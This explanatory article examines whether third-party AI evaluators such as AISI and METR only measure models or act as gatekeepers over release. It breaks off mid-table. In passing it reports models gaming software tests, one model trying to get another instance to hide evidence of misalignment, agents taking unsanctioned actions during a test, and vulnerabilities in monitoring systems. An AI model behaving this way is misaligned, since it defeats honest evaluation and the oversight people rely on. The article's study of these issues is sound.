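# Third-party evaluators of AI models as measurers and as gatekeepers

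## What do third-party evaluators do, and what separates measuring from gatekeeping?

A third-party evaluator of AI is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models, or examines its safety practices, and reports the results. The developer, the company that trains a model, normally decides when to release it and to whom. Outside testers concentrate on the most capable models and on a few severe dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act in ways no human intended. They usually produce a risk profile, in which they describe what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold up, without judging whether it should be released. People disagree about whether these testers only measure models or have become gatekeepers by beginning to control which models reach the public. Both sides use the words "measure"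 and "gatekeeper" loosely.

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, counts a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A few names recur:

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, for autonomy and for weak safeguards.
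- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce.
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR lives on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models.
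- Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, such as a model that underperforms on a test on purpose.
- Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the trade group behind AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions for an evaluation.
- SecureBio, another nonprofit, measures what models know and can do in biology.
- Commercial firms include Accenture, the consultancy that Anthropic engaged in September 2026 as an embedded evaluator, with access much like an employee's. The legal scholar Katja Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, describes a wider market of audit firms and start-ups, among them Credo AI and BABL AI, that check companies' use of AI against laws and standards.

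### From access agreement to release

An outsider cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission, so most third-party evaluations begin with a contract. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, and the other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

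METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in June 2026, illustrates how an evaluation works. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI then gave it access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, which presumably lacks the usual refusals. OpenAI also provided the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers), a set-up guide for its coding tool, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that testers want a copy without refusals because refusals hide abilities, and testing only the public version reveals little about what the model could do once an attacker has defeated its safeguards. Within METR, at the most restricted of six confidentiality levels, only the researchers on the project know about an unreleased model, and they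 refer to it by a codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

AISI uses four main testing techniques. Automated question sets are cheap and cover many topics. Agent tests give the model tools and a task with many steps. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help out of the model. Human uplift studies, which are slow and expensive, compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. AISI arranges its testing in three tiers. The light tier takes a few days of automated tests, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result there triggers a standard tier, which adds manual work. If that shows a big jump in ability, an elevated tier follows, which can take several weeks. AISI describes this system as an ideal it is working towards, and says it is an open question whether cheap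 tests can stand in for expensive ones. If a light test misses a danger, it won't trigger the more thorough tests that might have found it.

METR ran its suite of software tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which it succeeds half the time. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions more often than any public model METR had tested. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR did not consider any figure in that range reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. On three of four tests of biological knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested. The railfree version also identified a way around certain systems that screen orders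 for synthetic DNA, although a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient in practice, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Apollo tested the model for deliberate underperformance. In one test, the model guessed completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it tried to guess what Apollo was measuring, the trade outlet Forkast reported.

The evaluator reports to the developer before the launch. AISI drafts much of its report before it receives the model, including the methods, the scoring rules and the kinds of claim it expects to make, so that it improvises less when testing is rushed. The public account comes later, after more people have reviewed it. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it.

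Outside findings also go into the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. OpenAI published its card on 26 June, the same day as METR's post. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had shown the US government its plans and the model's capabilities, and at the government's request it gave a small group of trusted partners access before a general release. OpenAI says expert organisations and partners kept testing the safeguards during that preview while the company strengthened them. Testing can therefore continue after release begins. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of tests, fixes and more tests, after which the developer decides.

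### Safety frameworks and thresholds

Large developers connect test results to that decision through a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. METR prototyped the idea of scaling safeguards to measured capability, and many developers later built policies on it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes two stages of assessment that a company's internal teams carry out. They first check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires more protection or review. If it has, they add safeguards. In the second stage, they test those safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

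OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, sets out the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model meets the threshold if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws nobody has yet reported), of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached that view the night before, from its own tests and expert assessments. At launch it confirmed that the model met the threshold. In response, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*,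 it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted the saved copies, monitored everything the model did and added an alignment test that can block internal use.

OpenAI wrote that threshold, chose the safeguards, and judged whether the evidence met the threshold. The wording leaves much to judgment, including how many systems count as "many" and what counts as hardened.

Outside evaluators play a supporting role in this arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum says they can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, study the same question with their own methods, or contribute expertise the company lacks. It adds that none of this replaces internal processes. AISI would eventually like a firmer system, in which each threshold has a set of tests and the results that count as above it are fixed in advance. That would give the developer much less discretion and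 give more power to whoever runs the tests. If a score determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, and crossing it dictates what must happen next, then much of the decision depends on how the tester interprets the results.

### Five roles and one result

"Evaluation" covers at least five jobs, and a result that AISI published in April 2026 helps show the differences between them. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, on a simulated attack against a company's network. The exercise has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s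 cyber capabilities*.

The table shows how an evaluator in each role would word that result. The first three rows paraphrase AISI. The last two are invented, because AISI neither certified the model nor ruled on its release.

| Role | What the role adds | The Mythos Preview result in that role |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | What happened under stated conditions | The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens (units of text) and no active defenders. |
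| Interpreting | What the result means outside the test | The model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone has given it access. |
| Recommending | What somebody ought to do | Organisations should install security updates, control access and keep full logs. |
| Certifying | A formal statement about a standard | The model does not meet Standard X, which permits no complete run in ten attempts. |
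| Deciding | A binding choice about release or access | The developer may offer the model only to vetted security teams. |

Even the first row's result, three successes in ten attempts, is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds, though it is strong evidence that the model can do the task. If the attempts were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

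The step to interpretation is longer. AISI's test network had no defenders or active security tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore claims only that the model can handle weak targets, and says it cannot tell whether the model could break into well-defended ones. Groups that ran no tests can also interpret the results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* collected the public evidence to see whether Anthropic's claims held up. It took seriously the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was launched without catastrophe. The two sides disagree about what the results mean, and both can accept every number in AISI's report.

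A recommendation puts pressure on somebody, and it matters a great deal on whom. AISI advised organisations that an attacker might target, recommending basic security and a government scheme called Cyber Essentials. It offered Anthropic no view on release. If the report had told Anthropic to hold the model back, AISI would still have been making a recommendation, with no more formal power than before. But Anthropic would have had to launch against the published advice of a government institute, which is much less comfortable.

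Certification requires more than any of this. The certifier needs a standard with a pass mark and enough confidence in the test to vouch for the result. AISI has called the science "too nascent" for certificates meant to assure people that a system is safe. One complete run proves that a model can finish the attack, but a failure proves much less, because a better prompt, better tools or a larger budget might have produced a success. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the largest budget the institute tried. In April the model failed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI reported that by May a newer version of the model had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10. A certificate stating that the model could not complete Cooling Tower would have been out of date within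 weeks, even though the product name had not changed.

Deciding differs in kind from the other four. A decider needs authority and has to weigh things that the 3 in 10 result doesn't measure. AISI points out that the skills that let Mythos Preview break into a network also help people who defend networks, so a decision on release depends on who would get the model, what good they would do with it and what rival models already offer.

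### When does a tester become a gatekeeper?

The term "gatekeeper" comes from the law of corporate wrongdoing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor profit most from it but could have prevented it. He focused on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. An accountant is the standard example. If a company needs an auditor's signature before it can sell shares, the auditor can stop a fraudulent sale by refusing to sign.

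Since then the term has spread. Langenbucher finds no settled definition in the literature. Writers have applied it to banks, lawyers, rating agencies and a company's own directors, and she notes that Assaf Hamdani's version is broad enough to include internet service providers and handgun makers. She uses "AI gatekeepers" for three groups that check compliance with the law: established auditors and law firms, specialist newcomers, and public or publicly accredited bodies. METR and SecureBio fit none of these neatly, because they mostly measure abilities and do not check compliance with a statute. Some scholars want gatekeepers who only report. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modeled on money-laundering rules, under which a gatekeeper would pass its suspicions about a client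 to the regulator and have no further duty to intervene.

For AI models, a narrow definition of gatekeeping is more useful: the power to stop or set conditions on a model's release or someone's access to it. The looser usage makes every tester a gatekeeper, which erases the distinction between measuring and gatekeeping. In Kraakman's account, this power comes from being able to withhold cooperation that the client needs. Langenbucher makes the corresponding point about AI, that most checks are optional and a gatekeeper has no leverage over a firm that can do without it.

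Formal gatekeeping exists where a rule requires an evaluator's approval. Langenbucher's clearest example is car inspection in Germany, where the inspection body TÜV issues or refuses a sticker. Its decision binds the owner because the state has delegated that power to it. De facto gatekeeping arises without such a rule, when others treat an evaluator's finding as decisive. Langenbucher expects this kind of pressure to grow around AI, because investors and insurers may come to demand outside assurance.

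The formal kind is easy to recognise: one reads the rule. For the de facto kind, three questions help.

A finding affected a decision only if the decision would have been different without it. Frequent citation by the decider doesn't show this. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the finding, so in practice one has to compare what the developer planned before the finding with what it did afterwards, and allow for everything else the developer learned in between.

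*Could the decider practically ignore it?* Advice often changes decisions without controlling them. A captain who stays in port because of a weather forecast would answer "yes" to the first question, but the forecaster has no power over the ship. Advice becomes a gate when the consequences of going ahead anyway, such as lost customers, a broken public promise or an angry government, make it hard to ignore.

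*Can the affected party contest it?* Contesting it means seeing the evidence, answering it, and getting a second test or an appeal. The first two questions are about whether there is a gate at all, and this one is about how hard it is to get through. Formal gatekeepers often have such procedures, but nobody is obliged to create an appeals process for power that isn't officially recognized. Under the EU's AI Act, Langenbucher notes, an accredited body that withdraws a certificate must give reasons, and the company can appeal.

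By these tests, METR was not a gatekeeper for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing in the public record suggests that its findings changed the launch. OpenAI was free to set them aside, and its right to approve METR's text before publication gave it ample room to contest them. By contrast, the US government's request for a limited preview passes the first test because, by OpenAI's own account, it changed how the release began. It is unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

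Suppose a nonprofit ranks models every month by how well they resist requests for help with fraud, and banks start to buy only from the top five. The developer in sixth place can still launch its model, but the ranking has changed what the banks buy and therefore who has access to which models. If banks can still weigh the ranking against price and their own trials, and sometimes choose number six, the nonprofit merely has influence. But if the banks' insurer writes "top five" into its policies, the banks can no longer ignore the list without losing their cover, and the ranking has become a gate. This can happen without the nonprofit changing anything or even knowing about the insurer's clause, and the gap between fifth and sixth place may be smaller than the error in its test. An evaluator can thus become a gatekeeper through what other people do with its results. If it sincerely says that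 it only measures, that describes its intentions but not its effect. The sixth developer may have a complaint against the nonprofit if the test is bad or closed to challenge, but the insurer is responsible for the cut-off.

An evaluator can also act as a gatekeeper by declining to test, even though it then produces no finding. Imagine that only one outside group has the staff to test for help with biological weapons, and that it turns down a developer because four days are too few. If the developer runs its own tests and launches on schedule, the refusal has not changed the release decision. If it had promised a government or its customers an outside biological test before launch, the release has to wait, which is almost exactly the mechanism Kraakman describes. The group's power depends largely on scarcity. The developer could otherwise go to a second competent group, but the Frontier Model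 Forum itself says that few organisations can do this kind of testing. The developer also has no result to dispute and no method to criticise, so it can only offer better terms.

An evaluator that only measures can still refuse work. NPR reports that SecureBio had four business days with Astra before its release and went ahead with a narrower test. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that evaluators can only choose which terms to accept. If he is right, turning down bad terms is the main way an evaluator can protect the quality of its measurements, though each refusal comes closer to a veto as good evaluators become scarcer.

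## Why do many evaluators say they only measure, and who wants them to do more?

AISI has disclaimed power over releases from the start. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, presented to Parliament in November 2023, said that the new institute "is not a regulator", would not aim to designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. This was partly because evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its safeguards work. The institute would therefore give governments and companies early warning and leave the decisions to them. The government wanted its own testers because companies did most of the testing themselves and outsiders could not verify the results, and because some national-security tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

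Later statements took the same position. In February 2024 AISI described itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight", according to *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, which Buckley (2024) wrote for the trade association techUK. That November, after testing 16 models, AISI wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests are not "government safety certificates", that it never endorses a model as safe, and that the companies are ultimately responsible for their models.

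But the anniversary post also suggests that AISI wanted to do more than measure. Following an agreement between 28 international partners in Seoul in May, it was helping to work out thresholds for abilities that models should not have without safeguards. It also welcomed a government plan to give it a basis in statute, which it considered a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. It is less clear why a body that only measures would need power than why it would need independence. AISI may have meant only the power to obtain access, since it expected the statutory change to show developers how they should work with it.

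METR similarly says it publishes research and assessments so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. After its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, some people took METR for an auditor, and it replied that it had audited neither model. It said it had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected those findings to inform deployment. It also never had the final version of GPT-4. METR's priority was the science of evaluation, and it was happy for a government, a company's own team or another outsider to use its methods in real audits.

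The published work of CAISI and Apollo Research is a better guide to their roles than their mission statements. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to AISI, their measurements showed that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) interprets a danger for policymakers. It sorts scenarios in which people lose control of AI by how many people an event would affect and how badly, and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm.

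### From measuring towards advice

METR, called ARC Evals until December 2023, was giving consequential advice early on. In September 2023, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* described a forerunner of today's safety frameworks. A responsible scaling policy specifies what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous. ARC Evals was already consulting with several parties on these policies. Anthropic credited it with originating the framework that inspired the company's own, and called its expertise instrumental in designing Anthropic's evaluation procedures.

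METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also proposes accountability as one test of a policy, meaning that outsiders can criticise it and notice if the company fails to carry it out. METR had therefore helped design the rules that turn a test result into an obligation, though each company would apply them to itself.

Since then METR has also drawn conclusions about risk. In November 2025 it judged that OpenAI's models were very unlikely to bring about an AI takeover in the following six months, provided progress stayed on trend. METR first measured the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 2 hours 42 minutes. It then estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, allowed for the chance that OpenAI already had similarly capable models in internal use, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by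 April 2026. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for an AI to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to acquire resources, keep them and evade shutdown without human help.

The last comparison is the furthest from measurement. METR based its judgment that a 20-hour horizon is safe on how earlier agents had behaved outside the laboratory, not on an experiment. Those agents could solve hour-long coding problems and still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The conclusion also depended on assurances from OpenAI, for example that it had not trained the model in a way that would push it to hide misaligned reasoning. METR listed these assurances and said it had not verified them.

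In June 2026 METR went further and applied a developer's own standard, writing that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An outside body that states whether a model meets a published standard comes close to certifying the model, and METR seems to have seen this danger. It warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight", partly because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information.

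METR also reviews arguments that developers make about their own models. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Several more followed, the latest in November 2026.

METR advises both governments and developers. In March 2025 it recommended that the US government prepare to require reports of large training runs, outside oversight of developers' safety plans, and tighter security once models pass some level of ability. According to METR, its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on 30 September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes what evidence developers should produce and how they could work with METR to share it.

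AISI took longer to give developers public advice. When its first Frontier AI Trends Report came out in December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stressed that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations and did not assess real-world risk. On 12 October 2026 AISI published "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development", which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need. This doesn't contradict the earlier disclaimer, which covered only the trends report. But AISI's advice after testing Mythos Preview was for organisations that an attacker might target, and the new advice is for the companies that build the models. AISI also had a recent failure of its own to learn from, because agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

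Both bodies now interpret and recommend as well as measure. Neither has claimed a say over releases.

### The case for stopping at measurement

The first argument against evaluators doing more than measuring is that they lack the authority. METR is unelected, so if it could stop a launch, it would have power over the developer and everyone who wanted the product, and none of them could vote it out. AISI is better placed because it belongs to a government, but that government told Parliament that the institute would not be responsible for releases.

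This objection is strong against an evaluator that takes power for itself, but much weaker against a legislature that grants the power openly and attaches duties and appeals to it. The objection also does little to justify the present arrangement, since developers have no public mandate either when they impose risks on people who never bought their products.

Testing also takes different skills from deciding. Someone who can find out whether a model breaks into a network has no special knowledge of how useful the model would be to a hospital, or how much harm a three-month delay would do. Even a careful assessment can be narrow. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max left out misuse, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, widespread use in society and the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend). Whoever decides on release has to weigh all of these, along with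 the benefits.

That is a good reason not to let an evaluator decide alone, but it doesn't follow that the evaluator should keep quiet about the dangers it did study. The point about skill also applies to the people who decide now, since a developer's executives may be no better at weighing harm to outsiders.

A more practical worry is that if evaluators had power over release, they would lose access and the people they deal with would be less candid. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told METR about incidents in its internal use of AI, including the model's attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. If METR could have blocked the launch over such an incident, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a reason to review every disclosure first, and its engineers would have had a reason to write less down. METR sees value in trying out evaluations "without the additional friction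 of a formalized oversight relationship".

A law could solve part of this problem by requiring developers to give evaluators access, so that no company could punish a harsh finding by withdrawing it. It is harder to compel developers to be candid, because an evaluator can't demand a record of an incident it has never heard of.

The evidence so far suggests that evaluators can report unwelcome findings and keep their access. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, which also found vulnerabilities. The first report evidently did not deter OpenAI. However, neither finding could stop a product launch, and METR's published conclusions about the risk from OpenAI's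 models have been mostly reassuring. Nobody has yet seen how a developer treats an evaluator that advises against a launch.

The strongest premise is that the science can't yet support more than modest claims. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. When METR dropped seven tasks it had found to be faulty, the central estimate rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR's conclusion didn't change, because it depended on a much larger figure, 20 hours. But under a rule that required extra safeguards at three hours, whether the model needed them would have depended on those seven tasks. A fixed cut-off would have been even less useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the estimate depended on how METR scored cheating.

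Someone still has to decide, with the same poor evidence. If the evaluator only reports a range, a person who knows less about the test has to deal with the uncertainty. The immaturity of the science is a good argument against certificates and automatic cut-offs, but not against an explained judgment like the one METR gave in November 2025, which set out its assumptions and likely errors. Such a judgment may not be free of values, because it requires a view about which errors matter most.

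The policy writer Anton Leicht adds a political reason for restraint in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was the model under discussion. He argues that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can accuse the campaigners of creating work for their friends. His example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Leicht says the conflict was eventually resolved but arguably lost the bill a lot of support.

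He proposes that different organizations should carry out evaluations and oblige others to order them. Evaluators would become more strictly commercial, with less of a mission of their own. Government institutes and civil-society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and direct their work.

METR does not fit this design. It tests models, comments on federal policy, and proposes a way of assessing risk that includes a role for itself. It accepts no compensation for these assessments, which weakens the charge of self-interest, but an organisation can also want influence. Under Leicht's alternative, a commercial evaluator has to please whoever hires it. He tries to avoid this by making the customer a public body or a civil-society group, but developers have much more to spend. If they became the main customers, evaluators would have the sort of conflict of interest that has damaged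 auditing and credit rating. Separating testing from policy work would also sacrifice expertise. METR could advise Anthropic on its first scaling policy because it was developing the tests that such a policy relies on, and a firm with no interest in policy might never have had the idea.

### The case for doing more

Leicht also criticises measurement without consequences. He argues that developers publish worrying results and release the models anyway, and everyone gets used to it. If the results show serious present danger, he says, unrestrained release is a scandal and evaluators should publicly demand that it stop. If they only show where the technology is heading, release is acceptable, but the alarm around each new model is overblown and will leave evaluators without credibility when something worse arrives. He favoured the second reading. That reading is harder to defend now, at least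 for cyberattacks, after AISI watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network from start to finish.

Leicht's remedy is for evaluations to lead to a recommendation, on a scale from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. It should also be clear whether a result concerns the present model or only the trend. Outsiders could then check later whether anyone had raised a false alarm. This seems at odds with his wish to keep evaluators out of policy, but he would also accept a neutral body combining the results and making the recommendation instead. He does not say who that body would be, which is a large gap because making the recommendation is the most contested part of the job.

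A finding can protect people even if nobody is required to act on it, though some people claim otherwise. The UK government says that AISI helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are in wide use. It reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The government calls this about a 40-fold improvement but doesn't show how much of it AISI caused. Published findings can also help the targets of an attack prepare, whatever the developer does. But all of these benefits depend on someone wanting to act, and a finding alone can't stop a developer that understands it and still prefers to launch.

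Developers also have money at stake in how they interpret a result. They might play down a danger, but Leicht notes that a frightening result can also be good advertising, because a model that could help a hacker must be powerful. The developer can take either approach, since it grants the access and chooses what to feature in the system card. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom argues that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal while those developers race to justify billions in investment. The article also describes a dispute in which the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, showed almost none of its evidence. It concludes that there is no neutral way to settle such a dispute.

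This is a good argument for having somebody other than the developer interpret the results. But evaluators have interests of their own. Leicht points out that dramatic findings get them press and social media attention, while a careful estimate of how often a model misbehaves gets very little. An evaluator with a veto would bring that bias to the decision. Evaluators don't need a veto to publish their reasoning along with the result, which would let others correct for the bias.

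The best argument for a larger role is that evaluators often understand the evidence better than anyone else who is free to discuss it. For example, OpenAI had told METR about bad behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had seen some itself, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. An official who saw only a table of incident counts would probably be alarmed by the incidents and reassured by a large drop in their number.

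Evaluators can know the evidence well and still not have enough of it. METR's view that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models rested partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared, because METR trusted none of its own time-horizon figures. Experts can also explain what a result means without making the final decision, as expert witnesses do in court. The argument therefore supports letting evaluators interpret results and give advice, but giving them power over a release needs further justification.

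### Trahan's proposal

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants evaluators to do more than measure. In a statement that Zvi quotes at length in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, she says the leading AI developers should not be operating on the honour system, but that the federal government can't verify every model itself and shouldn't try. She wants it to accredit private organisations that would work inside those developers, examine how they handle safety, and alert federal and state enforcers to any failure.

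A draft federal law from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, set out the idea in detail. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", and that every large frontier developer would have to retain one for audits and assessments. CAISI, itself an evaluator, would thus supervise other evaluators. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says that the verifiers would continually assess whether a developer's safety framework achieves "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The office prefers private bodies because it considers them more agile than a federal regulator.

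In July Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a bill developed from the draft, with two co-sponsors from each party. Her office announced it in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. Fathom applauded the bill for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard, letting verifiers compete on methods, and allowing the government to revoke the licence of a verifier whose work doesn't hold up. Whitford (2026) reported in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* that by 1 September Trahan was pressing a House committee to take up the bill and calling existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt".

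The proposal addresses some of the arguments for restraint. A licence would give the verifier a public mandate that the government could revoke. Developers would be legally required to retain a verifier, although they might still look for a lenient one. The verifier would report failures, and enforcers would decide the remedy.

It does less to address the immature science. A test can't measure whether protection against catastrophe is "acceptable". The verifier would need a view on how much risk the public should bear, or a government rule that settles it. The verifier and the enforcer may also be less separate in practice than on paper. Trahan's reason for using private bodies is that the government can't check every model itself. An official who can't check the model can't easily check the verifier's account of it either, and would have to be bold to overrule a licensed expert who says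 a developer has fallen short of the standard.

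## Can an evaluator report risk without making value judgements?

An evaluator that only measures aims to report how dangerous a model is and let others decide how much danger is acceptable. Philosophers of science have argued since about 1950 over whether anyone can do this. Defenders of the value-free ideal think scientists should justify their findings without relying on moral or political values. They and their critics agree that such values may properly affect which problems scientists study and how they treat human subjects. They disagree about whether these values may also affect the rest of the work, from choosing a test to wording the result.

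The main argument against the ideal of reporting risk without value judgements concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Evidence rarely rules out error, and some errors do much more harm than others.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the premise, shared by most of his opponents, that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

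Rudner thought the usual arguments for values in science were too weak. Scientists choose topics for moral reasons and have biases, but a defender of value-free science can reply that choosing a topic comes before science and that bias is a failure to do science properly. Neither reply works for deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, if accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.

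Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with the reasoning but rejected the premise that scientists should accept hypotheses. He thought they should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decisions to whoever has to act.

Richard Jeffrey's best argument concerns a batch of polio vaccine. Suppose that tests on a sample make it likely, but not certain, that the batch contains no active virus. Whether the probability is high enough depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore give either the doctor or the vet the wrong answer. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the monkeys. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can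 each decide whether it is high enough.

This argument applies well to AI. The same finding about a model's skill at breaking into networks might inform a decision about a general release, a preview for twenty security firms, or the developer's own internal use. An evaluator that simply calls the model safe has to guess which of these the reader has in mind.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He seems right that a person can be 10% confident of something without holding a second belief about that confidence. But to report a risk, an evaluator has to stop checking, write down a figure and send it to people who will act on it. Steele's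 *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, on pragmatic grounds that include the form in which they must communicate their results.

Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties, because it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis a probability and would be hard to apply even with one. AI evaluators face the same difficulty, since they seldom have a defensible probability to report. METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and a judgement about how dangerous the model was, but no probability that the judgement was wrong.

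### How a 10% risk can support opposite decisions

A simple release decision illustrates Jeffrey's division of labour. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of L1, holding back a safe one causes a loss of L2, and correct decisions cause no loss. The expected loss is p × L1 from releasing the model and (1 − p) × L2 from holding it back. Holding it back therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than L2/(L1 + L2).

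Two officials receive the same report, which estimates a 10% chance of disaster. They agree about how bad a disaster would be but not about how much harm a delay would do.

| | L1 | L2 | Cut-off | Expected loss from releasing | Expected loss from holding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 100 | 5 | 4.8% | 10 | 4.5 | Hold |
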